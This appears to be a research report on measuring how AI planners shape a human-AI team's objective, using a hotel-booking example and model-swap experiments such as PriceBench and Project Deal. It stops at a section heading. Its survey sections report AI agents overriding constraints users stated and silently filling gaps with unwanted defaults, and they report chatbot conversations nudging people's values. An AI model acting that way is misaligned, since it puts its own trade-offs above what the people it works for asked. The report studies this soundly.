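# Measuring how much an AI planner shapes the objective a human-AI team pursues

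## What an AI planner decides when it carries out a human's instruction

People now give AI systems whole tasks in a sentence or two, such as booking a hotel, fixing a bug or finding hiking boots, and leave the system to work out the steps. These instructions almost never cover every choice the task involves. For example, someone who asks for a hotel may not have decided how much extra they would pay for a shorter walk. The AI system then makes that decision, because it has to book a particular hotel. The goal that the person and the system end up pursuing may therefore depend on which AI system did the work as well as on who asked. This dependence can be measured, at least in part, and economists and computer scientists have started to do so.

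In this report, an instruction is whatever the person tells the system to do, including any limits. The AI planner is the AI model that turns the instruction into a plan or a choice. The team is the person and the planner together, as the source of the final behaviour. The team's objective is the ranking of outcomes, including trade-offs, that this behaviour serves. "Team" has a stronger meaning in management research, where *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines human-AI teaming as people and intelligent agents collaborating to achieve shared goals. A measurement of influence can't include a shared goal in its definition of a team, because it is supposed to find out whether the person and the planner share one.

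### Ana's hotel

Ana asks an AI planner to book her a hotel for one night near a conference venue. Four hotels have rooms. Suppose she cares only about price and walking time, and each extra minute of walking bothers her as much as the last. Her trade-off weight is the number of euros she would pay to save a minute of walking. The best hotel for her is the one with the lowest price plus weight times minutes.

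| Hotel | Price (euros) | Walk (minutes) | Total at 5 euros per minute | Total at 10 | Total at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 300 | 25 | 425 | 550 | 800 |
| Q | 400 | 12 | 460 | 520 | 640 |
| R | 520 | 4 | 540 | 560 | 600 |
| S | 420 | 15 | 495 | 570 | 720 |

Moving from P to Q costs 100 euros and saves 13 minutes, or 7.69 euros per minute. Moving from Q to R costs 120 euros and saves 8 minutes, or 15 euros per minute. So P is best for anyone whose weight is below 7.69, Q for anyone between 7.69 and 15, and R for anyone above 15. None of these weights is a mistake, so a student and a surgeon with a bad knee can reasonably hold different ones.

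A planner that books S, however, has done the job badly whatever the weight is, because Q is 20 euros cheaper and 3 minutes closer. S is worse than Q by 20 euros plus three times the weight.

This is the difference between competence, which is how well a planner achieves a given objective, and the objective itself. Replace a planner that books S with one that books Q, and Ana gains under every possible weight. Replace a planner that books P with one that books R, and whether she gains depends entirely on what her minutes are worth to her. (The verdict on S does lean on the assumption that only price and walking matter. If S serves a breakfast that Ana likes, booking it may be perfectly sensible.)

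### Why the instruction leaves the weight open

The phrase "near the venue" doesn't specify a distance. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) define underspecification as the omission of essential requirements, which allows several valid but inconsistent behaviours. Their running example is a trip adviser whose developer set the tone and forbade it to handle transactions, but forgot to say whether it should warn travellers about the weather or remind them about visas.

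*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes underspecified requests from ambiguous ones. An ambiguous request has several readings, which a careful reader can notice in the wording. An underspecified request states the problem clearly but leaves out information needed to solve it. Nothing in the wording shows that anything is missing, so a model can fill in values without asking or saying so, and still answer confidently. The missing information in that paper is facts about a case rather than preferences, but a missing trade-off weight seems to cause the same problem.

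Ana could improve her instruction, but only up to a point. She could state a weight for walking, but she would also need weights for the cancellation policy, the noise, the neighbourhood and the reviews. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this with a problem that economists have studied for decades. An employer who wanted perfect obedience would need a complete contract, one that fixes the reward for every action in every state of the world. No one can write such a contract, because people fail to foresee circumstances, thinking and drafting take effort, and some things are hard to describe unambiguously. Sometimes people also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. The paper is about the reward functions that engineers give to AI systems, and *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends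 its argument to language models.

Human workers can work under incomplete contracts because law and custom supply implied terms. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, a worker paid only for each box she carries across a room will still walk around a vase in her way, because she knows that breaking it would lose her money, damage her reputation or at least embarrass her. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Implied terms would also help Ana's planner, which should not book a hotel in the wrong city even though she never ruled that out. But they leave many choices open, such as whether to value Ana's minute at 8 euros or 16.

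When neither the contract nor custom settles a question, somebody needs the authority to decide it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to make the final decision, and real authority, which is effective control over it. Ana keeps formal authority because she can always cancel. The planner has a good deal of real authority because it has read all four listings and she has read none.

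Ana may not have a weight yet. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that people often form a preference only once they see examples or get an explanation. Someone who has never heard of lug depth (how deep the tread on a boot is) can't answer a question about it. In their small study, 25 people shopped for an imaginary sweater and considered ten features one at a time. All of them asked for examples or an explanation on at least one feature before stating a preference. In *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for flight and hotel booking, simulated travellers reveal some preferences only when the agent shows them something relevant, such as that a flight includes a meal. Ana may well not know what 13 minutes are worth to her until she sees P and Q side by side.

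When an instruction leaves a gap, planners usually don't ask the user how to fill it. In the real coding sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) analyzed, agents such as Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found that agents writing research reports usually stated an assumption and carried on, even when they noticed a gap. How often a planner asks also depends on its harness, the software that manages the model's context and tools. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), the same model asked the user in 31.8% of runs in one harness and 10.5% in another. A study that attributes a gap-filling habit to a planner should therefore hold the harness fixed.

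### Four kinds of influence

A planner can affect what Ana ends up with in four ways:

- It can achieve the same objective better or worse. It books S where a more careful planner would have booked Q.
- It can fill in a trade-off that she left open. She asks for something near the venue, and it books P.
- It can depart from a trade-off that she stated. She tells it that she will pay up to 12 euros for each minute saved, which makes Q the right answer, and it books P anyway.
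- It can change what she wants. She starts out valuing a minute at 5 euros, talks the trip over with the planner, ends up valuing it at 20, and asks for R.

Filling in, departing and changing the human all count as shaping the objective, because each makes the team's behaviour serve a different ranking of hotels from the one it would otherwise have served. Doing the job better or worse doesn't count, because it only changes how well the team does on the same ranking. If it did count, every improvement in AI would be measured as influence over people's goals, and a planner that stopped booking S would look as if it had imposed something on Ana.

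"Shaping" is a neutral term here. A shop assistant who explains that boots come in different widths has shaped what the customer wants, and the customer will probably be grateful.

AI agents are usually scored on whether they finish a task, which can miss whether they respected the user's constraints. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented each of 48 computer tasks in a full version and six degraded versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either vague or missing. It tested five models in four harnesses on every version, and scored separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it respected the constraints in the full version, including any it had not seen. Degrading the goal cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Degrading the constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0, so an evaluator who checked only completion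 would have missed most of the effect. The 73-point drop does not estimate how often agents violate constraints in ordinary use, because the benchmark deliberately puts restricted tools within their reach.

For ordinary use there is Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, who went through 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents and extracted 16,118 episodes in which the developer pushed back. Their categories line up roughly with three of the four kinds of influence. Code that was plain wrong, a matter of competence, turned up in 17.82% of episodes. Misread intent turned up in 26.95%, and in 44.10% of those the developer had left a consequential gap which the agent filled with something plausible and unwanted, for instance infinite scrolling where the developer meant numbered pages. Violations of a constraint that the developer had stated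 were the most common, at 38.33%. (An episode can fall under more than one heading.)

Not every broken instruction is evidence of a different objective. Tang and colleagues attribute 73.68% of the violations to a failure to follow an instruction that the agent had clearly received, and 4.91% to a default, such as a supposed best practice, that overrode what the developer had asked for. These percentages are uncertain, because the AI model that assigned the causes agreed with expert labels only 72% of the time. If Ana's planner loses track of her 12 euros and books P one week and R the next, that is a failure of competence. If it books the cheapest room every week, whatever weight she states, the team is ranking rooms by price alone, which isn't how Ana ranks them. A departure from instructions shapes the objective only if it has a consistent direction, and you can't tell that from one booking.

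Changing what the human wants is the hardest of the four to detect, because afterwards the planner may follow Ana's wishes perfectly, so the booking matches her current preferences. Detecting the change requires measuring her preferences before the conversation or comparing her with people who never had it.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas and filled in a standard questionnaire about values. Before writing about one of the dilemmas, some of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the rest read a fixed text of AI-generated considerations. The researchers had told the models to support the person's reasoning without recommending anything, and their prompt named no values. The people who talked to a model still moved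 towards personal over social values, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations relative to the readers. By the next dilemma, which they handled without a model, the difference had nearly disappeared. The effect was small and short-lived, but it may last long enough to influence a booking, which takes less than ten minutes.

Some shifts may last longer. In the experiment reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), the share of people who preferred to discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% after 28 days of daily personal conversations with one. Among people whose conversations stayed off personal matters, the share barely changed (20.2% to 19.0%). This is a preference about AI itself, though, so it is weak evidence that a month of hotel bookings changes what people will pay for a shorter walk.

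The sweater shoppers don't fit clearly into either of two of the kinds. If Ana had no weight until the planner showed her P next to Q, the planner did not replace an existing weight, but its choice of examples helped produce the one she now holds and will carry into her next booking. It seems best to count this as changing what the human wants, even though she had no weight to begin with.

### What models do with a gap like Ana's

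*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models from eight providers on a case very close to Ana's. Kireyev built 3,600 choice tasks from 179 real New York hotels. In each task, he told the model that it was booking a room for one night, listed two or three hotels with details such as price, stars and review score, and asked it to pick one by letter. He stated no preference about money or quality. He ran each task twice with the order of the hotels swapped, so that a habit of picking the first option would not be mistaken for a preference.

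On identical tasks, the average price of the room booked ranged from $247 a night for GPT-5.4 to $393 for Phi-4 Mini. Differences in skill alone don't explain this range. If they did, the better models should have booked similar rooms, but the averages for the most decisive models still ranged from $247 to $346.

Kireyev distinguishes how consistently a model's choices follow price and quality from how the model trades one against the other when choosing a room. He expresses this trade-off as the dollars the model will give up for one extra point on a ten-point review score. Greater consistency inflates a model's sensitivity to price and quality together, so dividing one sensitivity by the other cancels that effect and leaves the trade-off. Across 18 models, the more capable ones were more consistent (a correlation of 0.63 with a public capability index), but the trade-off showed no such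 relationship with capability. It ranged from 68 to 1,071 dollars per review point, a factor of about 16, and differed even among closely related models: 107 dollars for GPT-5.4, 222 for its Mini version and 500 for its Nano version. Someone who switched from GPT-5.4 to Nano to save on computing would also get, without asking for it, an agent willing to pay nearly five times as much for each extra review point.

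This is almost the distinction between competence and objective, though not quite. A planner that booked S every single time would be admirably consistent.

Five of the models, all small and open-weight, had no measurable lean because they chose the first-listed hotel in 88% to 100% of cases, regardless of what it was. If Ana's planner is one of these models, whoever orders the listings decides her trade-off.

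Kireyev can't tell what causes a model's default preferences, because the models differ in training data, architecture and later tuning all at once. Developers choose some defaults deliberately. For example, Anthropic says that *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models, "directly shapes Claude's behavior". But presumably hardly any developers deliberately chose a dollar value for a review point.

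The dollar figures are not very reliable. In a check on six models, asking for reasoning before the answer lowered Phi-4 Mini's figure from 1,020 dollars per point to 147, and adding a mild client persona raised Gemma2 9B's from 70 to 215. The ranking of the models was much more stable, so the finding that some planners favor quality and others price looks solid, at least for New York hotels. Kireyev also compares the models with published estimates for human bookers, which run from about zero to 61 dollars per point, while the median model is at 269. This comparison is rough because the human studies measured different things in different ways, and no people have done these particular tasks.

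The experiment also has no user like Ana, who could state a budget, look at the booking and object, or change her mind. *PriceBench* shows how planners fill in what an instruction leaves open when nobody intervenes. Randomized model swaps, in which people get one planner or another by chance, could measure how much of that remains when a real person is involved.

### Hard cases

Suppose the planner books P, and Ana gets a confirmation with an address and a price. She never learns that Q and R existed, so she has no complaint. This still counts as filling in, because the definition depends on which trade-off the behaviour served, and the behaviour served a weight below 7.69 that did not come from her. Plenty of software works this way by design. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) describes a pattern called "default and edit", in which the software fills each gap in the request with a value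 of its own, and the result stands until somebody changes it. One of its examples is a tool for building audio scenes by voice, which picks the volume and position of a new sound when the user has only named the sound. That user can hear the result and turn it down, but Ana can't edit a choice she doesn't know about. Unnoticed defaults are also missing from Tang and colleagues' figures, because they could count only the episodes in which a developer objected.

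Now suppose that Ana's weight is 10, and the planner, knowing nothing about her, books Q. That is exactly what she would have picked. Did the planner shape the objective? It helps to split the question. The team's objective depended on the planner, because a planner with a stronger taste for bargains would have booked P on the same instruction. The team's objective did not differ from Ana's. So the planner filled in a trade-off and happened to match her. It would be otherwise if the planner had worked out her weight from her past bookings, so that a different history would have led it to a different hotel. Then the number came from Ana, and the planner only passed it along. (Whether her approval afterwards would make a lucky default her own is a question about endorsement, and it bears on ownership rather than on who supplied the number.)

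Models often guess correctly what a prompt leaves out, but a model update can undo this. Yang and colleagues drew up 60 plausible requirements for three kinds of task, left some of them out of each prompt, and checked whether models met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the models met the unstated requirement with more than 98% accuracy. But when a developer replaced a model with a newer version from the same family, large drops in accuracy were nearly twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that a reader could skim, a quality the prompt hadn't asked for but someone had probably come to rely on. The models tested (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Llama 3) are now old, and newer ones may guess better, as the stronger ones in the study did, but the planner would still be guessing what the human wants.

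In the messiest case, the planner gives Ana a shortlist of P and Q, leaves out R, and lets her make the final decision. If her weight is 10, she takes Q, as she would have done with R on the list. If her weight is 20, she still takes Q, but she would have taken R if it had been listed, so by her own reckoning she is 40 euros worse off (640 against 600). The omission also makes her choice less informative. Choosing Q from all the options would show that her weight is between 7.69 and 15, while choosing Q over P shows only that it is above 7.69.

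The kind of influence depends on why R is missing. The planner may have stopped searching too early, which would be a failure of competence. In the simulated markets of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), most models contacted only a small subset of the businesses, even when many more were available. Or the planner may have found R and dropped it because it judged 520 euros too much. In that case it applied its own weight to price before Ana saw any options, and so filled in her trade-off just as it would have by making the booking. If she had told it that money was no object, the same omission would depart from her instruction. Ana can't tell these three cases apart by looking at the list. An experimenter could begin to separate them by lowering only R's price. If R then appears on the list at 430 euros, price was keeping it off.

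A missing option can also affect what Ana wants. If she never sees a four-minute walk, she may never find out that she would pay for one. Putting R back may not fix that, judging by a shopping benchmark that Saracay and colleagues built. Their simulated users start with few preferences and acquire more only when the agent asks the right question, shows the right example or explains something. The team succeeds only if the right item is among the five recommendations and the user can recognise it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the user's full preferences from the start. After five turns of conversation with a user who was still working them out, the team succeeded 27.6% of the time. In some of the failures, the right item was on the list but the user could not tell it from the others.

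## How to test a planner's influence by swapping the model

The most direct way to test whether Ana's planner shaped her booking is to give the same instruction to a different planner and see whether the booking changes. This experiment is a model swap, and the resulting change in the team's behaviour is the planner effect. Kireyev swapped 28 models this way, but under a single instruction that expressed no preference. To compare the planner's influence with the person's, an experimenter also has to vary the instruction.

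### Running the experiment

The first step is to keep the human's input the same for every planner. Ana writes her instruction once, and the experimenter sends it word for word to each planner, along with the same list of hotels and prices. If she wrote a new instruction for each planner, differences between the bookings might come from the new wording or from something she learned from an earlier booking.

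The second step is to assign planners to users at random. If users picked their own, those who chose a cheap model might also prefer cheap hotels, and a difference between users would look like a difference between planners. An experimenter who can send every saved instruction to every planner doesn't need to assign users, but should still randomise the order of the runs, because prices and models can change during the experiment.

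The experimenter should record the exact model version, because behaviour can change even when the name barely does. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, gave shopping agents a fixed, generic request in a mock online shop. When they moved from the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash to its official release, purchases shifted substantially between products, and a bias towards the bottom row of the page became a bias towards the top row. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, took a further precaution when they replayed people's saved prompts on two image generators. They reran every prompt on both generators in the same period, including the one its author had used, so that an intervening update could not be mistaken for a difference between the generators.

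Next, the experimenter repeats each pairing of instruction and planner, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) ran each pairing 100 times in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They point out that setting a model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, because of how the hardware runs calculations in parallel. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how altered prompts affect models, used only one run per pairing, so its figure for the prompt's influence is an upper bound that may include chance variation. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which AI models traded on behalf of employees, ran each type of market twice because of this variation.

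Finally, the experimenter gives several models the same set of instructions, because swapping models under one instruction reveals the planner effect for that instruction only. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets under 12 versions of the task, with three runs of each pairing. Presenting the tweets in batches of six raised the share labelled as hate speech in three models and lowered it in four, a difference that testing one model would not have revealed.

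Repeating one pairing of model and task wording many times can't replace crossing models with wordings. For offensive language, sampling error alone gave an estimate a margin of ±1.5 percentage points. The margin grew to 1.6 points with run-to-run variation included, 11.1 with variation between versions of the task added, and 12.8 with variation between models added. An experimenter who repeated only one pairing would have been very confident in a number that a reasonable change of wording or model could move by ten points.

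### Splitting the variance

Once the bookings are in, the experimenter can split their variation into four parts. Haase and colleagues and Reiter and colleagues both use this model, written here for hotel prices:

$$Y_{imr} = \mu + I_i + M_m + (IM)_{im} + \varepsilon_{imr}$$

Here $Y_{imr}$ is the price of the room booked when instruction $i$ goes to model $m$ for the $r$-th time, and $\mu$ is the overall average. $I_i$ is how far the instruction moves the price from that average, and $M_m$ is how far the model moves it. The interaction, $(IM)_{im}$, is whatever the pairing adds beyond those two effects. The last term is chance: how far one run lands from the average for its own pairing. If every pairing has the same number of runs, the variances add up:

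$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sigma^2_I + \sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{IM} + \sigma^2_\varepsilon$$

Suppose Ana's two instructions are "Keep it cheap" and "Make it comfortable", and there are two candidate planners. Under "Keep it cheap", model 2 books P (300 euros) 60% of the time and Q (400 euros) 40% of the time. Every other pairing produces the same hotel on every run. The average prices are:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average |
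|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep it cheap" | 300 | 340 | 320 |
| "Make it comfortable" | 400 | 520 | 460 |
| Average | 350 | 430 | 390 |

The two instruction averages are each 70 euros from 390, so the instruction component is 70 squared, or 4,900. The model averages are each 40 euros from 390, so the model component is 1,600. If the effects of instruction and model simply added up, model 1 would pay 390 − 70 − 40 = 280 euros under "Keep it cheap". It pays 300, a difference of 20, and the other three pairings also differ by 20 in one direction or the other, so the interaction component is 20 squared, or 400. Only one pairing varies by chance. Its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 100², or 2,400, and averaging this with zeros for the other three pairings gives a chance component of 600.

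The total is 7,500. About 65% of it comes from the instruction, 21% from the model, 5% from the interaction and 8% from chance.

The interaction matters to Ana, even though it looks negligible as a percentage. Swapping model 1 for model 2 costs her 40 euros if she asked for something cheap and 120 euros if she asked for comfort. The planner effect is the average of the two, 80 euros, but neither request changes her cost by that amount.

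The example also shows why the repeats are necessary. With a single run per pairing, the experimenter would record either 300 or 400 euros for model 2 under "Keep it cheap". The model's share would be 11% if the result was 300 and 50%, the same as the instruction's, if it was 400. With ten runs, the average for this pairing would typically be off by about 15 euros, and with a hundred runs by about 5.

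### Why the shares are not a property of the team

Suppose we keep the same two models but replace "Make it comfortable" with "Nothing too expensive". Model 1 then books P under both instructions. Model 2 behaves as before under "Keep it cheap" and books Q every time under the new instruction.

| Source of variation | "Cheap" and "comfortable" | "Cheap" and "nothing too expensive" |
|---|---|---|
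| Instruction | 4,900 (65%) | 225 (10%) |
| Model | 1,600 (21%) | 1,225 (54%) |
| Interaction | 400 (5%) | 225 (10%) |
| Chance | 600 (8%) | 600 (26%) |
| Total | 7,500 | 2,275 |

The model now has by far the largest share, although the planners have not become more influential. The average gap between them has shrunk from 80 euros to 70. The model's share rose because the two instructions are similar, so the instruction accounts for very little variation. Likewise, replacing model 2 with a near-copy of model 1 reduces the model's share to almost nothing. An experimenter should therefore publish the gaps in euros next to the percentages.

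The percentages describe variation across a set of instructions and models that someone chose to compare. Ana and her planner are a single pairing, which has no variation between instructions or models to divide, so "65% instruction" doesn't mean that Ana decided 65% of where she slept.

The experiment by Haase and colleagues shows the same dependence in real data. They asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 different prompts, and measured the originality and number of ideas. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality, and the model for 41%. In the same answers, the prompt accounted for only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas, and the model for 51%. None of the prompts had specified a number. An instruction usually does little to control something it doesn't mention, so a study of Ana's cancellation terms would probably attribute a larger share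 of the variance to the planner than a study of her room prices would.

The choice of prompts also mattered. Four of the ten were small variations on the basic request, such as a rewording or added typos, and they performed about the same as the original. Another, which told the model it was the most creative person on the planet, tripled the variance between models. A study that used only the small variations would presumably have found that the prompt explained a much smaller share of the variance.

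In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), AI models judged whether chatbot answers were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety rating, and the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. But Messing required all the wordings to keep the same task, rubric and answer format. The result shows that paraphrasing the prompt hardly matters, but changing the instructions could still matter a great deal.

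Messing also treats the prompts as a sample from all the prompts someone might have used, but treats the models as fixed, because people usually pick models deliberately and don't care about models in general. This seems right for a travel company choosing between two planners, since it only needs to know about those two models but its customers will type thousands of different requests. The company would do better to draw its test instructions from real requests than to invent one for a cheap trip and one for a comfortable trip, and it would need many more than two.

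### When more than the objective changes

A planner can affect the price without affecting the objective. In the worked example, every booking is P, Q or R, and each is best for some trade-off weight, so the differences between models can reflect different weights. Suppose a third model books S for 420 euros whenever Ana asks for comfort, where model 1 books Q for 400. The 20-euro gap would be counted in the model component, although it results only from a failure of competence.

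A planner that ignores price can also appear to have a moderate price preference. Some of the small models in *PriceBench*, for example, nearly always booked the first hotel on the list. If the experimenter shuffles the four hotels, a planner that always books the first one pays 410 euros on average, because that is the average of the four prices. This falls between what a planner that favors cheap hotels would pay and what one that favors comfortable hotels would pay. The experimenter can detect the problem by changing the instruction, since this planner's average stays at 410 euros regardless.

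It helps to test the model's competence separately. Allouah and colleagues gave models choices with exactly one right answer, such as several identical products, one of them slightly cheaper. With a 1% discount, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheaper product in more than 63% of trials and GPT-4o in more than 25%, while larger discounts produced far fewer errors. Those models are old, but the test is easy to repeat on any planner before a swap. If a model can't reliably choose Q over S, we can learn little from its choice of P over Q.

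Swapping the model may also change the software around it. Jahani and colleagues had people try to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for either DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3. By default, DALL-E 3 came with a second model, GPT-4, which silently rewrote each prompt before the image generator received it. The researchers suppressed most of this rewriting for one group and left it on for another. The rewriting removed 58% of the improvement that DALL-E 3 otherwise brought. Someone who only switched from one product to the other would have attributed the combined result to the image model.

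There is no agreed way to account for differences in harnesses and default settings. Haase and colleagues used each provider's default settings and counted them, along with any system prompt, as part of the model. Messing counted differences between harnesses as differences between prompts. Haase and colleagues' method would therefore attribute the effect of a change in harness to the model, while Messing's would attribute it to the prompt. To measure the model's influence, the experimenter should keep the harness and tools fixed. If the question is which product Ana should use, the experimenter can swap everything at once but should not credit the model with the whole effect.

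### People who would have changed the instruction

Keeping the instruction fixed can misstate a planner's influence, because people react to what the planner proposes. Suppose Ana's weight is 10 euros per minute and she asks for "a hotel near the venue". One planner proposes P, and she asks for something closer. Another proposes R, and she says it is too expensive. Both then book Q. The swap with a fixed instruction shows a gap of 220 euros, but in real use the gap disappears after one reply.

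Jahani and colleagues measured the effect of such reactions in a case where they widened the gap between models. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to an image generator and gave each at least ten attempts at reproducing a target picture. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than people with DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on a scale of image similarity (about a fifth of a standard deviation), and wrote prompts that were 24% longer. When the researchers replayed the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3, similarity rose by 0.0084. So the better model accounted for about half of the gain, and people's adaptation to it for the other half.

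That split depends on whose prompts the experimenter replays. On DALL-E 2, the DALL-E 3 users' longer prompts did only 0.0020 better than the DALL-E 2 users' own, a difference that could be chance. Holding the longer prompts fixed and swapping the model therefore gives a model effect of roughly 0.0144, or 88% of the gain instead of 51%. Both figures are valid, since the longer prompts help only a model that can follow them. Part of the gain therefore belongs to the combination, and dividing it between the model and the prompts requires a further rule, such as the Shapley value from game theory.

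The researchers told each person which picture to reproduce, so the experiment measured competence and says nothing about whose trade-offs won. Its design would suit Ana's case well, though. Assign people to planners at random, let them argue with the planner as much as they like, save everything they type, and replay their opening instructions on the other planners. The replay shows what the planner does with the gaps in an instruction, and the live sessions show how much of that survives the person's objections. (The later messages are harder to replay, because "something closer" makes no sense to a planner that has already proposed R.)

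### Leanings that all the candidates share

A swap measures how planners differ, so it can't detect a bias they all share. If both planners book R whenever someone asks for a hotel near the venue, the model component is zero, even though both have valued a minute at more than 15 euros, a figure Ana never gave them.

*PriceBench* contains a likely example of a bias that models share. All 20 models whose trade-offs Kireyev could estimate well value a review point above the published range for people. If that rough comparison holds, they all pay more for good reviews than their users probably would, and swapping one for another would show only that some overpay more than others.

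Choosing planners from different companies may not help much. Kireyev also estimated how strongly each model favours particular hotel chains, and two models from the same provider were no more alike in this than two from different providers. Models can also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Suggested causes include overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning. These could plausibly give models similar preferences too, though the evidence in these two papers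 is about errors.

Agreement between models doesn't prove that they share a leaning. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known claim that language models all give much the same answers to open-ended requests. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But nobody had put the request to a matched group of people, who might well have thought of rivers too. They also found that the original study's measure often counted answers with different ideas as near-duplicates just because they responded to the same prompt. Likewise, two planners may both book Q because Ana's instruction points to Q, or because nearly anyone would book it.

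An experimenter can find some leanings that models share by changing the options instead of the model. All three of the main models that Allouah and colleagues tested favoured products in the top row of the page. Swapping models alone would not have revealed this. The researchers found it by shuffling the products, because a product's position on the page shouldn't matter to a buyer. There is no such neutral answer for how much a minute of Ana's time is worth. Adding a planner with a known weight on time, say 5 euros per minute, would at least show that the same instruction could have led to a different hotel. To find out which hotel Ana would have picked herself, the experimenter still needs people who book without any AI.

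## What model swaps have shown in negotiations made on people's behalf

Negotiation suits model swaps because it ends in a price, so the experimenter can see which planner got the better one. But the two main experiments that used instructions from real people seem to contradict each other. In *Project Deal*, run by Anthropic, the choice of model affected the results, while asking for tough bargaining made no clear difference. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) traced most of the variation to the instructions and found that better models changed little.

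### Project Deal

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers went into the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone.

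Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two of the markets, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most powerful model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people later swapped the goods traded in it. They learned which market was real only after filling in a survey. Many participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare the models using the same person and interview.

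| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

(The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.) A couple of dollars is a fair amount when the median item cost $12 and the average $20.05, and the gap was sometimes much wider. The same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Two extra deals is also a lot, because each person made only about five in each mixed market. That figure is based on the 364 deals across the two mixed markets counted by the blogger dgallitelli (2026), who summarised Anthropic's technical appendix.

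These effects show what one person gains by using Opus when about half of the other agents are Haiku. If everyone switched to Opus, the sellers' extra $2.68 and the buyers' saving of $2.45 would nearly cancel, and the average price would rise by about 23 cents. The gain of two extra deals would probably shrink too, because Opus agents may have won some of those deals from Haiku agents.

Comparing whole markets can't show how many deals would vanish, because the totals differed by 46 even between two markets with the same people, prompts and model. There were 782 deals in all, so the two all-Opus markets must have had 418 between them. The real one had 186, which leaves 232 for the other.

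Opus probably pursued the same objective as Haiku, but more skilfully. A seller has to trade off price against the chance of a sale, much as Ana trades off price against walking. If Opus had only put more weight on price, it should have sold at higher prices but closed fewer deals. It got higher prices and also closed more deals, so hardly any weighting of the two would favour Haiku. Haiku's results therefore look like hotel S, which is worse than Q at every weight.

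That verdict is right only if people wanted money and deals, and not all of them did. One participant told Claude that he wanted his coworkers to think of him as nice, so getting an extra three dollars from a colleague might have left him worse off. More deals aren't always better either. In the real market, an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

Prices and deal counts also can't show whether the two models pursued different goals for the same person. Haiku might have spent someone's budget on books and Opus on sports gear, both at good prices. An experimenter could find out by comparing what each model bought for the same person. One employee left the choice entirely to the planner by asking Claude to buy itself a gift for under $5, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls.

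The survey, in which participants looked at their results from all four markets and ranked them, comes closest to testing whether people liked what they got. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. But 28 people are too few to show much. A significant result required a split of at least 20 to 8, and even if 60% of all users preferred Opus, a survey of this size would produce a split that uneven only about one time in seven.

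People also rated the fairness of individual deals, from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off. This seems plausible, since someone judging a single deal has little reason to object to paying $14 for something a better agent would have bought for $12. Or they may have noticed and not minded, because they cared more about which things they got than about two dollars.

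### Did the instructions really not matter?

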